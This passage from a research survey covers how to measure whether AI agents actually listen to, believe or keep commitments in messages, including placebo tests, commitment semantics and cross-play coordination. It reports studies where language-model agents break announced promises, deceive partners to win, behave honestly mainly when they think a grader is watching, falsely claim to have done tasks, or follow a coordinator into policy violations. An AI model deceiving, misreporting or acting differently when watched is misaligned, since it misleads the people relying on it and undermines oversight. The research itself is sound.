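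4. Multiply the two to get p(*a*, *m*), and add up over all messages to get p(*a*).
5. Put these numbers into the formula.
6. Repeat for many games and average the results.

Suppose there are two equally likely messages, and the listener picks action A with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. Otherwise it picks B. The two likely combinations (A after the first message, B after the second) each have probability 0.45, and the two unlikely ones 0.05. Each action has probability 0.5 overall, so p(*a*) p(*m*) is always 0.25. The formula gives

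2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

A listener that always followed the message would score 1 bit. Because step 2 weights messages by how often the speaker sends them, the score is zero if the speaker only sends one message, even if the listener would follow any message it received. An experimenter who wants to measure only the listener's behaviour could weight all messages equally.

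### How averaging can hide a listener

In a hypothetical example, one robot announces "left" or "right" equally often, and a second robot hears it in two kinds of place. In a corridor, the two pass safely if both keep to the announced side. At a pair of charging points, the second robot should take the one the first did not announce. The second robot chooses correctly 90% of the time in both places. After hearing "left", it therefore goes left with probability 0.9 in the corridor and 0.1 at the charging points.

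If half the meetings happen in each place, an observer who pools them will find that the second robot goes left half the time, whether the message was "left" or "right". All four combinations of message and action have probability 0.25, so every logarithm is log 1 and instantaneous coordination is zero. Causal influence, which the experimenter calculates within each meeting before averaging, is 0.53 bits in both places. Lowe and colleagues make the same point with a speaker that always announces its action truthfully and a listener that always picks the best response. When the payoffs are random, each action is the best response equally often, so instantaneous coordination is expected to be zero even though the listener uses every message.

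### Messages that predicted actions and had almost no effect

To test the measures, Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on matrix games, in which each agent picks an action and a table gives each agent its reward. Each agent had two, four or eight possible actions and four, six or ten possible messages, respectively. In each round, one agent, chosen at random, sent a message, the other replied, and then both acted at the same time. Both could see the two reward tables and both messages. Their interests only partly overlapped, and each learned from its own reward by REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes an action more likely when it brings more reward than expected.

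When the tables stayed the same from round to round, the agents did not learn to communicate. They settled on one action, or cycled through actions if their interests were opposed. When Lowe and colleagues drew new random tables every round, which made the other agent harder to predict, the messages did carry information about the sender's next action. In the two-action games, speaker consistency was 0.19 out of a maximum of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), against 0.001 for agents that sent random messages. Plots of the policies also showed one agent clearly signalling its next move.

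The listeners hardly responded to the messages. The lowest possible causal influence in the published results is the natural logarithm of the number of messages, or 1.386 for four messages, although the algorithm as printed would give 0 for a listener that ignores every message. The average in the two-action games was 1.408. Causal influence was within 2% of the minimum in 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games.

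Lowe and colleagues then changed the training to find out why the agents signalled. In one version, they replaced every message with a random one before either agent saw it, so the messages the agents sent could not have affected anything. These were the results for the two-action games:

| Training set-up | Speaker consistency | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery of messages | 0.20 | 1.43 |
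| Random message in place of the real one | 0.20 | 1.42 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 1.39 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 1.41 |

The signalling was a by-product of the network's design. An agent's message and action came from separate output layers on top of the same hidden layers. For the agent to choose good actions, the hidden layers had to learn to sort the games by which action to take. The message layer used this information too, so the agent tended to send different messages when it intended different actions, even if the message layer's weights were random. When messages and actions came from separate networks, the correlation between them almost disappeared.

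To find out why the listeners did not use the correlation between an agent's messages and its actions, Lowe and colleagues trained further networks to predict an agent's action with and without its message. Leaving the message out barely reduced their accuracy, because the reward tables already contained most of the information the message gave about the action. The same pattern of accidental signalling appeared when the agents played repeatedly and remembered the last five rounds.

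The average reward is practically the same in all four rows, so comparing rewards would not have misled anyone here, but speaker consistency would have. Lowe and colleagues don't claim that this failure is common, but they expect it could happen wherever actions and messages share layers. In language-model agents, actions and messages share nearly all layers, since one network produces both.

Jaques and colleagues, who had introduced speaker consistency and instantaneous coordination, were working on causal influence at the same time. They used it in training by giving an agent extra reward when its actions or messages changed what other agents did. Lowe and colleagues report that these agents performed better in several multi-agent settings. High causal influence in such a system shows that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence that the messages were useful, because misleading messages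 also change behaviour.

### Replacing messages between language models

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, apply these ideas to language models that pass each other internal activations instead of text. Messages raised accuracy on competition mathematics problems by 15 percentage points for the smaller of two Qwen3 models and by 10 points for the larger. When the messages were about a different problem, accuracy still rose by 8.3 and 8.1 points. Much of the gain therefore came from receiving a message at all, regardless of which problem it was about. The samples were small (60 and 40 problems), so the exact split is uncertain, but the result is a good reason to distrust a higher score as evidence of communication.

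A nearly unchanged score can also hide the effects of messages. On school arithmetic, messages lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 1 point overall. Zhang and Emu found that a message about the wrong problem lowered it by about 6 points, and that replacing that message with the right one recovered about 5. The right message was no better than one the receiving model generated for itself with the same amount of computation, so even useful content did not require a second agent.

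Text messages need the same kind of control. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) reports that models changed some answers when given a message from another question, and also when given no message but with the answer options shifted by one place. Exact reruns reproduced every original answer, so the changes weren't random. The definition of positive listening uses a blank message for comparison, so a model whose answers change with any extra text would count as listening. A better comparison is a placebo, meaning a message of the same form with irrelevant content.

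*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) used both comparisons. In teams of four language-model agents, two specialists and a coordinator prepared a recommendation for a fourth agent, the executor, on office tasks such as payments and account access. The executor could check that a required condition was met and then act, act without checking, or do nothing. Zhu recorded the first three agents' work once and then gave the executor the real message, no message, or a placebo, which was a neutral text in the same format. The executor broke the policy in 21.4% of cases with the real message, 5.0% with the placebo and 1.0% with no message. So about 4 percentage points of the increase came from getting any message, and about 16 from what the message contained. The size of the effect depended strongly on whether the coordinator had recommended checking or acting directly.

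In a second set of tasks, the executor could learn how to check the condition only from the message. The real message raised the rate of safe completion by 74.2 points compared with no message. Because Zhu designed these tasks to require the message, the result shows that the method can detect when an agent acts on a message, but not how often agents do so in ordinary work.

A stricter test is to change the message's conclusion and see whether the receiving agent's answer changes with it. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, tested this with models that had their own evidence for answering a question and also received another model's draft answer. In all 11 combinations of model and task, making a correct conclusion wrong lowered accuracy, and correcting a wrong one raised it. Smaller edits, which changed only the final answer and one sentence,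 had a significant effect in four of nine combinations.

If anything, these models relied on the message too much. Of 2,667 questions that they could answer correctly without help, they got 297 wrong after reading the message. In 77 of the 82 such cases that Gong and colleagues examined, the model had adopted the same wrong answer as the sender. A second attempt without the message produced far fewer errors (2 against 17 in one comparison). Calling the message "unverified tool output" instead of a teammate's work made no detectable difference on the task with enough data to tell. This last result matters for the Fraunhofer definition because the receiver may have been responding to text in its prompt without representing the agent that wrote it.

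In other settings, the apparent source of a message does matter. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), four small language models played repeated two-player games with and without a one-sentence message before each round. The agents switched actions between consecutive rounds 64% of the time without messages and 19% of the time with them. To isolate the latest message's effect, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and changed only that message. For Qwen, one of the models, the partner's real message reduced the expected rate of switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Unrelated text reduced it by 7.4 points, but the same kind of text presented as the partner's message increased it by 8.2.

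Results were weaker for the other three models. Unrelated text steadied Falcon about as much as a real message did, and for Gemma and Granite a real message made almost no difference compared with no message. But Granite had switched far less in the full games with messages, so the effect there probably built up over several rounds or came partly from Granite's own messages. Qwen's play became 4.7 points steadier when it saw only its own messages. A language model's message can therefore predict its next action partly because the model reads the message back, which is another way speaker consistency can arise without a listener.

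The averaging problem also occurs in these games. Lorè and colleagues gave the models either a cooperative or a self-interested message after the partner had made one of two moves. For Gemma, the choice of message shifted the expected rate of switching by 12 points after one move and by 24 points in the opposite direction after the other. Averaging over the partner's moves would have made the effect look much smaller.

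Agents may respond to messages that people cannot understand. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, told pairs of language-model agents to exchange ten numbers before a game, without giving the numbers any meaning. The agents' actions varied with the numbers their partners had written. When a computer program supplied random numbers instead, the researchers found no such effect in single-round games. This shows only that something in the partner's numbers made a difference, not that the agents had agreed on a code.

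Listening can occur even when messages barely predict the sender's next action. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, calculated a version of speaker consistency for a Gemma model under different instructions. In a two-player game, messages carried about 0.5 bits about the sender's next action under benevolent or neutral instructions. Under instructions to deceive, they carried 0.02 bits, because the agent promised cooperation whatever it was about to do. Yet in a four-player game with a shared resource, a lone deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 7.1 points per round with messages and 3.8 without. The others may have believed the deceiver, but they could also talk among themselves, which might explain the difference. Replacing only the deceiver's messages would test this.

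### Fluent replies

A language model can write a sensible reply to almost any message, so a sensible reply is weak evidence that the message changed what the agent does next. Suppose one coding agent writes "I am changing lines 40 to 60" and another answers "Understood, I'll stay clear of them." The reply depends on the message, but the second agent's edits may not. An experimenter could test this by changing the line numbers in the message and checking whether the second agent edits different lines.

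In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents two features to add to the same software, with each agent working on its own copy. The agents used up to 20% of their steps on messages. When they could message each other, most models' changes conflicted less often, but the share of tasks in which both features worked did not change significantly. So the agents used what they learned about where their partner was editing, but they often failed to use, or never discussed, what the partner's code would do. In one case they agreed on line numbers and never mentioned the parameter values their code had to share.

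Khatua and colleagues also reviewed 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. The models date from 2025 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the strongest), and newer ones may well do better, but the lesson about measurement doesn't depend on the model. An evaluator would have inferred close teamwork from the number of messages alone, although many were vague, repetitive or wrong, and would have concluded from the success rate alone that the channel did nothing.

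A message may have no effect because it lacks the information the listener needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which was delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent can truthfully report a 50% chance that the order is right, and neither learns anything from the other's report. They need to exchange the connector types. A message can also be complete but hard to use. Chu and Shen sent a model a full table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, and the model looked up the correct entry in 22 of 25 cases. With a reasoning limit eight times as high, it was correct in all 25.

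### A changed action and a changed belief

The Fraunhofer indicator covers messages that change beliefs or commitments, whereas causal influence measures a change in action. A message can produce either kind of change without the other. An agent might follow a message because it now believes the content, because disagreeing has bad consequences, or because its training favours going along with others. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that four of six models tended to conform more when votes were public. Making votes public adds no information about the question, so at least some of this agreement probably had nothing to do with belief.

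Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, studied what happens inside models that give in to a majority. A model might first complete "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located" with Madrid, then read three scripted agents that all answer Rome. Nobody mentions Spain. Ni and Zou used a method that translates a network's internal activity into words to check whether the original country was still detectable when the model switched to the majority's answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the original country ranked among the top 100 words 85 percentage points more often than controls such as an unrelated country. The difference was 22 and 24 points in two other models, and only 3 in a fourth.

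This is suggestive, but a model could work out "Spain" from the question alone even if it no longer relied on that answer, and Ni and Zou call what they found a premise, not a belief. Another of their results shows that the action depends on more than the message. With the same messages from the majority, Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own first answer and on 89% when that answer was hidden.

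*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite gap. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and three of them kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, Huang and colleagues privately asked the other seven for their answers. In turns that followed an assertion of the false answer, the seven gave it privately 51.6% of the time but endorsed it in the discussion only 19.7% of the time. They still gave false answers when asked for their own view rather than what the group had discussed. Measuring only the public messages would have missed more than half of the influence.

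A private answer is still only behaviour, and an agent trained by reinforcement may have no way to give one. Beliefs should affect many different choices, so another approach is to look for effects that the message did not directly call for. Suppose a robot receives the signal for "the left aisle is blocked" and turns right. It may have learned only to turn right at that signal. If it also sends a second robot round by another route, and later plans a delivery that avoids the left aisle, the message has changed something that the robot uses to predict its surroundings. *The Rules We Live By* treats beliefs as dispositions, and on that view these effects are enough to say that the robot has a belief about the aisle.

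## When does a message create a commitment?

A robot that signals "the left aisle is blocked" gives its partners information that anyone can check by looking at the aisle. If it instead signals "I'll clear the left aisle by noon", its partners are entitled to hold it to that and can plan their afternoon routes accordingly. The first Fraunhofer indicator covers both kinds of message, but they need different evidence. Unlike a belief, which belongs to the listener, a commitment holds between two agents and can exist even if the listener doubts that the speaker will keep it.

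### Private intentions and public undertakings

Researchers have long disagreed about what the second signal means. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, adopted a library of message types that defines each type by what the sender must believe or intend, and by the effect it wants to have on the receiver (FIPA, 2002). For example, to inform another agent, the sender must believe that the receiver doesn't already know the content, as Singh (2018) points out in *Service-Oriented Computing*. Under FIPA's definitions, a robot that promises to clear the aisle expresses an intention to clear it.

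The computer scientist Munindar Singh had already proposed the main alternative in *Agent Communication Languages* (1998). He argued that communication is public, so its meaning should depend on the social context and not on private mental states. On this view, a promise commits the sender to the task, whatever the sender intends. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025) give an example from football in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*. When the referee says "foul", there is a foul and the state of the game changes, but a player saying the same word doesn't have this effect.

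In practice, the two accounts differ in what an outsider can check. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) applies both to a promise. Anyone who sees the message can verify that the sender has committed itself to a task, and can later see whether it did the task. To verify that the sender intends to do it, an observer would have to know the agent's inner workings, which is often impossible. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (2011) therefore argues that nobody can check compliance unless meanings are public.

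An operator can ask a language-model agent how committed it is to a rule. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents first stated how committed they were to following a rule and then came under pressure to break it. A judge rated every statement at least 4 out of 5 for commitment, but the agents still broke the rule in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. Because the agents all gave much the same answer, asking them did not help predict which runs would break the rule, though a more specific question might have.

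The public account has a weakness too, because observers have to agree on which words create a commitment. Chopra and colleagues note that a "quote" can be an offer to sell or just the last price on a stock exchange. Older agents labelled their messages by type, whereas language-model agents write ordinary sentences.

### A delivery for a payment

*Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012) defines a commitment as a relation with four parts, C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The debtor commits to the creditor that it will bring about the consequent if the antecedent becomes true. Suppose a courier agent offers to deliver a crate to a shop for 10 euros. The deadlines below follow an example in *Tosca* (2017), where the customer has ten time units to pay after a quote and the merchant then has five to ship.

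| Hour | Event | Courier's commitment to deliver | Shop's commitment to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Courier: "I'll deliver your crate if you pay 10 euros within ten hours" | created | none |
| 2 | Shop: "Agreed, we'll pay" | no change | created |
| 6 | Shop pays | detached, with delivery due by hour 11 | discharged |
| 9 | Courier delivers | discharged | none |

*Detached* means the condition has come true, so the courier now owes the delivery unconditionally. *Discharged* means the debtor has done what it committed to do.

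If the shop hasn't paid by hour 10, the courier's commitment expires and the shop has violated its own. If the shop pays and no crate arrives by hour 11, the courier has violated its commitment. The shop, as creditor, can release the courier ("never mind, we'll collect it"). The courier, as debtor, can cancel by withdrawing the offer, but if it has already taken the money, the shop will reasonably call that a violation. A debtor can also delegate the task to another agent, and a creditor can assign its claim to someone else.

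In the table, the shop's "Agreed" leaves the courier's commitment unchanged. Chopra and colleagues describe a sale with a different antecedent, in which the buyer's acceptance alone obliges the seller to supply the goods. *A mechanism for discovering semantic relationships among agent communication protocols* (2024) explains that an agent may make its commitment depend on a commitment by the other. If the courier had offered to deliver once the shop *committed* to pay, it would have owed the delivery from hour 2, before any money arrived. Two agents that read the same offer in these two ways will disagree about who broke the deal, so even a promise between two agents depends on a shared rule about what messages do.

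If a courier commits to a delivery without a deadline, nobody can establish a violation, because the courier might still deliver tomorrow. When there is a deadline, an observer may be able to tell before it passes that the courier has abandoned the commitment. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) proposes watching the actions of the agent that made the commitment for signs that it has given up on the promised outcome, such as a courier repeatedly driving away from the shop.

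A plan differs from a commitment because it has no creditor. An agent may drop its own plan when circumstances change, but a debtor needs the creditor's permission to drop a promise. *CivBench* (2026) measured how far language models carried out their own plans over the next ten turns of the strategy game Civilization VI. They scored between 48.2% and 65.8%, with half credit for plans they partly carried out. The score can't distinguish poor follow-through from dropping a plan because circumstances have changed.

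### Promises that the agent cannot keep

A chatbot that writes "I'll remind you tomorrow" may be unable to run again until the user returns. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an *empty commitment*. It differs from a broken promise because the agent could not have kept it. An observer can tell this from the agent's tools as soon as the agent makes the promise. An agent that writes "a colleague will call you back" has the same problem if it cannot pass on the request, since it cannot commit somebody else on its own.

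Tang and colleagues sent 293 requests for later action to four small open models without tools. In 37.2% of replies, the model made an empty commitment, and in another 8.7% it claimed to have already done something it hadn't. The combined rate for GPT-6.1 Sol was 4.4%, although that model also served as the judge. An automatic checker found the failures, but it sometimes mistook a polite refusal for a promise. Allowing for such mistakes, they put the rate for the small models at 31.5% or more.

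Telling the small models what they could not do lowered their failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0%. A similar description made no difference when they had a scheduling tool, and they still made some promises without calling the tool that would have carried them out.

An agent can also fail to keep a promise because it no longer has a record of it. Gürcan and Challenger point out that a language model doesn't by itself guarantee that commitments persist, and suggest storing them outside the model. If a courier agent misses a delivery, it is worth checking whether the agent had a van and still had the order in memory before treating the failure as bad faith.

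### What would a selfish courier do?

Under the public account, even a vending machine makes a commitment when it displays a price. The courier's promise is evidence of social behaviour only if it affects what the agents do. An experimenter can check whether the courier delivers even when it would earn more by keeping the money, whether the shop pays in advance because of the promise, and whether the shop responds if the courier breaks it.

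Two agents that care only about their own money can pass all three tests if they expect to meet again. Suppose a delivery costs the courier 6 euros. It earns 4 euros from each honest trade and 10 if it takes the money and doesn't deliver, after which the shop never pays it again. If there is a probability *p* of another trade after each one, an honest courier can expect 1/(1 − *p*) trades in total, including this one. Honesty then pays better when

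4/(1 − *p*) > 10, or *p* > 0.6.

A shop pays a courier because it predicts that the courier will deliver. If the courier breaches the agreement, the shop stops paying because it expects another breach. Each agent may have a model of the other, but neither needs a rule that promises are binding.

A last round removes the incentive to keep a commitment. Once the courier has the money, the experimenter can create a last round by telling it that the shop is closing for good, which makes *p* zero. The news has to come after the payment because, if both agents knew in advance which trade was the last, a selfish shop would refuse to pay for it. The courier would then have nothing to lose by cheating in the trade before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier trade, back to the first. Trading under a new name each time also removes the incentive, because no shop can link the courier to an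 earlier breach. A selfish courier will cheat in both situations.

A courier that delivers anyway may still not care about the promise. It may deliver every crate out of habit, or because it thinks a grader is watching, like the late version of o3 that mostly kept its word when it believed the grader valued honesty. To test this, the shop can pay the courier the same money without a promise, or pay it and then release it from its promise. If the courier delivers just as often in these cases as when the promise binds it, the promise made no difference. The shop can be tested in the same way, by comparing a case where it loses 10 euros to a courier that broke a promise with one where it loses 10 euros to a courier that never made any.

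### Promises without a future

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in six single-round games, so breaking an announcement could not affect later rounds. The prompt included the model's own announced action and those of the others, and instructed it to maximise its outcome. The announcements were *cheap talk*, meaning that they did not themselves affect the payoffs and nothing enforced them. On average, the models kept to the announced action in 43.4% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash did so least often (31.8%), and the smaller of two Qwen3 models most often (70.6%).

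In one of the games, each player has 5 tokens and can put any number of them into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. GPT-5 departed from its announcement in 83% of cases. An agent that never contributes anything would do so at the same rate, because five of the six possible announcements are above zero. The smaller Qwen3 model never departed from its announcement in this game. It may have treated the announcement as a promise, or it may have just repeated the number in its prompt.

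Many of the departures hurt nobody. In another game, every player's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so an agent that promised more effort than the others can cut back without affecting them. Every departure by GPT-5 in that game helped GPT-5 without hurting the group. Across all games, models took 72.9% of the chances to gain without harming the group and 38.4% of those to gain at its expense. This may show some restraint, although the two kinds of chance arose mostly in different games.

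The main weakness of the experiment is that the experimenters, not the models, wrote the promises. They did this so that every model would face the same choices. Under the public account, a promise that somebody else writes in an agent's name does not bind that agent. Most models broke the promises without acknowledging this in their reasoning, which suggests that they gave the promises little attention.

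### Ten rounds of announcements

In a second experiment, the agents wrote their own announcements. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put five agents in a group for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. It then saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others. The table shows how often agents kept to their announcements when all five ran on the same model.

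| Game | Main difficulty | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | a shared bill rewards expensive orders | 3.3% | 73.3% | 1.6% |
| El Farol Bar | the bar is fun only if under half go | 50.7% | 63.4% | 1.4% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | too large a catch ruins the lake | 25.8% | 46.2% | 89.9% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | someone must bear a cost for the rest | 70.8% | 38.1% | 34.3% |
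| Public Goods | contributing helps the others most | 74.5% | 80.2% | 12.4% |
| Weakest Link | the lowest effort sets the reward | 84.7% | 100% | 75.0% |

No model was reliably honest or dishonest, and the percentage of announcements a model broke is hard to interpret without looking at what its agents promised. In the Public Goods game, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the last, while Claude went from 100% to 8%. GPT-5.2's rate fell because it had mostly stopped promising to contribute, whereas Claude's fell because it had started to contribute. The difference shows in their payoffs. The average payoff in this game is 5 plus half the average contribution. In the last round it was 5.03 for GPT-5.2 and 6.07 for Claude, so the GPT agents contributed about 0.06 tokens each and the Claude agents about 2.1.

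Breaking an announcement can also benefit the group. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off. The GPT agents nearly always broke their announcements by ordering the expensive dish, yet they played very steadily. The steadier play that Lorè and colleagues saw with cheap talk is therefore not evidence that agents keep their promises.

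Where agents broke their word most often, they had usually written the breach into their private plan beforehand (over 90% of the time for GPT-5.2 and Llama in the Diner's Dilemma). In the Volunteer's Dilemma, however, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's breaches followed its plan. Shi and colleagues warn that the plan is only text the model has generated and may not reflect how the model reaches its decision, so it may not be the evidence about intentions that the FIPA account needs. The agent also saw its plan again just before it acted, so the plan may have influenced the choice as well as predicting it.

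The prompts did not state the number of rounds, so the agents did not know that the tenth would be the last. The prompts also told the agents to maximise their payout. An agent would have had to disobey this instruction to keep a promise that reduced its payout, which makes the low rates less surprising.

### Reliance and deals between rivals

Shi and colleagues also mixed models in the Diner's Dilemma. When one Llama agent played with four Claude agents and announced first, it earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated announcements as binding and the others treated them as cheap talk. If the Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish, these payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap one in about half the rounds, compared with nearly all rounds among other Llamas, so it did adapt to its partners. But the all-Llama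 groups chose the cheap dish after announcing the expensive one, which doesn't look like trust in announcements. Changing only the Claude agents' announcements would show whether Llama relied on them.

The Diner's Dilemma is also a poor game for studying reliance. With five diners, ordering the expensive dish adds 5 in enjoyment and 1.20 to a diner's share of the bill, so the diner gains 3.80 whatever the others order. A selfish agent therefore has no reason to respond to the others' promises or breaches. In the courier example, the shop's best choice does depend on whether the courier will deliver.

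Promises matter more in *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a four-player war game based on Risk. Players could negotiate in private and make any deals they liked, such as not attacking each other, but nothing enforced those deals. A pool of agents based on six language models kept 70.2% of their agreements, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7%, and human players kept 65.4%. The deals were useful to the agents, whose win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3% when they refused all negotiation.

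When the prompt told agents to deal with only one partner, they kept 77.0% of agreements instead of 70.6%. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that repeated dealings make agents more reliable. The selfish courier would also be more reliable if it expected to trade with the same shop again, because it would have more to lose. When the prompt told agents to deceive if necessary, the rate fell to 62.2% and they won 32.7% of games. Breaking promises seems to have helped them win, at least against opponents that were not playing the same way. A player about to win no longer needs its allies, so comparing how often players kept agreements just before a win and earlier in the game would help to separate respect for promises from concern about the future.

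A breach may also be a misunderstanding. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examined apologies between language-model agents in games with a cooperative and a selfish option. After some apologies, both agents cooperated as proposed. In one exchange, Claude proposed the cooperative option and then chose the selfish one while its partner cooperated. In another, it described both agents choosing the selfish option as cooperation. An agent that mislabels the options can break its promise while believing it has kept it. Its partner can't detect this mistake from the choice alone, but could ask which option the agent considers cooperative before deciding how to respond.

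## Does the agent change its plan when another agent's intentions change?

Two agents that mean different things by "cooperate" can both try to cooperate and still fail to do what the other expects. An agent could avoid this by meeting the second Fraunhofer indicator, which is to work out what its partner is trying to do and plan around it. But an agent can also adjust to its partner without inferring any intention, by reacting to the partner's last action or extrapolating from its habits.

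### A handover in a warehouse

Suppose a small robot has to hand a crate to a larger one at the end of an aisle, and must pick the aisle before the larger robot sets off. The larger robot's last five trips were to aisles 1, 2, 3, 1 and 2. It has just received an order for screws, and its map shows the screws in aisle 1. A small robot that reacts to the last move goes to aisle 2, one that predicts the next move from the pattern goes to aisle 3, and one that infers what the larger robot wants and believes goes to aisle 1.

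To test for inference, an experimenter can keep the five trips the same and change only the item ordered, say from screws to paint, which the map shows in aisle 4. A robot that uses only the record of trips won't change its plan. A robot that changes its plan may have learned only a link between screws and aisle 1. So the experimenter can also change the larger robot's map to show the screws, wrongly, in aisle 5, and let the small robot know. The screws are still in aisle 1, and a robot that has learned the link, or that goes wherever the screws are, will wait there. Only a robot that takes account of its partner's false belief will wait in aisle 5.

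Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others *theory of mind*. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in simulated environments, credits work in cognitive science with the idea that false beliefs are the critical test of this ability.

### Swapping partners

Agents that learn together from a global reward may never need to infer anything, because each can simply learn habits that fit the other's. A *partner swap* tests for this by pairing an agent with partners it was not trained with. Researchers call an agent's score with its training partner *self-play* and its score with a partner from another training run *cross-play*. Suppose two teams each have one player in role A and one in role B. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score as

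XP = ½ [ *J*(A from team 1, B from team 2) + *J*(A from team 2, B from team 1) ],

where *J* is the average score of a pair. A large drop from self-play to cross-play means that the agents relied on arbitrary habits from their own training.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, use a game in which such a habit is easy to see. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by switching on a light, which has no penalty, or remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which has a 5-point penalty. Either of them can also end the game for a point or less.

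In one team, "light on" may have come to mean cat, and in another, dog. Both teams score 10 in self-play. After a swap, every guess is wrong and both mixed pairs score −10, so the gap between self-play and cross-play is 20 points. Removing the wall scores 10 − 5 = 5 with any partner that guesses what it sees. If *p* is the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice means it, signalling is worth

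10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10,

which is more than 5 only if *p* is above 0.75. With a stranger, Alice has no reason to put *p* above one half, so she should remove the wall.

Several language models did not change their plans when another agent's intentions changed. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that neither meaning of the light was more natural than the other, but used the light anyway. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the opposite of Gemini's intended meaning to be the natural one.

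When the prompt said that the partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. It then switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so its copy could learn nothing from the light. GPT-5.2's plan therefore depended on what it believed about its partner, and it would score highly on an intervention test, even though it predicted poorly how its partner would read the light.

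Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall, as they should have, but did so less often when Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light", which left the payoffs unchanged. Hayler and colleagues also point out that the game can't distinguish weak reasoning about the partner from a failure to notice that nobody has agreed on a code.

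### Strangers in the kitchen

Reinforcement learning researchers have worked for years on this problem, which they call *zero-shot coordination*. Other-Play, a well-known method from 2020, uses the symmetries of a game to discourage arbitrary choices. For instance, if cat and dog are interchangeable, a code that would fail when they are swapped gets no reward in training. The designer has to specify the symmetries in advance, which is often hard.

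A common testing ground is Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and have to deliver dishes. In Overcooked V2, a correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. In some kitchens, only one cook can see the recipe. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier methods with programs written by language models. The table gives the average score with a partner from the same run, then with a partner from another run of the same method.

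| Method | Cook can watch the partner start the dish | Informed cook can press a button to reveal the recipe | Cooks must work out a code during the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 172 / 36 | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 |
| Other-Play | 149 / 47 | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 198 / 191 | 138 / 137 | 161 / 155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 / 196 | 134 / 134 | 174 / 172 |

A score of −81 means that agents that did very well with their own partners made roughly four more wrong deliveries than right ones. Judged only by their self-play scores, they would have seemed a good team.

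In each run, a language model had two hours to write a program that would then play the game without further help. The model could test the program only by having it play against itself. Each run had its own workspace and differently worded instructions, which told the model to aim for a high score with independently written partners. In Hayler and colleagues' experiments, somewhat older models wrote their programs in one go and coordinated badly even in simple games, so the newer models and the chance to revise may both have helped.

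High cross-play scores can also come from similarity. If every run of a model writes a similar program, the programs will work together without adapting to each other. Programs from different companies' models also worked together and scored above the best earlier methods, but those companies train on similar kinds of text. Chirra and colleagues accept that shared knowledge may have helped. They don't think memory of the benchmark alone explains the results, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard kitchens, and its programs also coordinated well in two new ones (66 and 77 points with strangers, against 74 and 81 with their own partners).

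How demanding a partner swap is depends on the new partners. Most researchers swap between training runs that differ only in their *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this is too easy by building 11 versions of Other-Play that differed in technical details. In a card game called Yokai, agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from another, so in this game swapping seeds was a fair substitute for swapping in agents built by different programmers.

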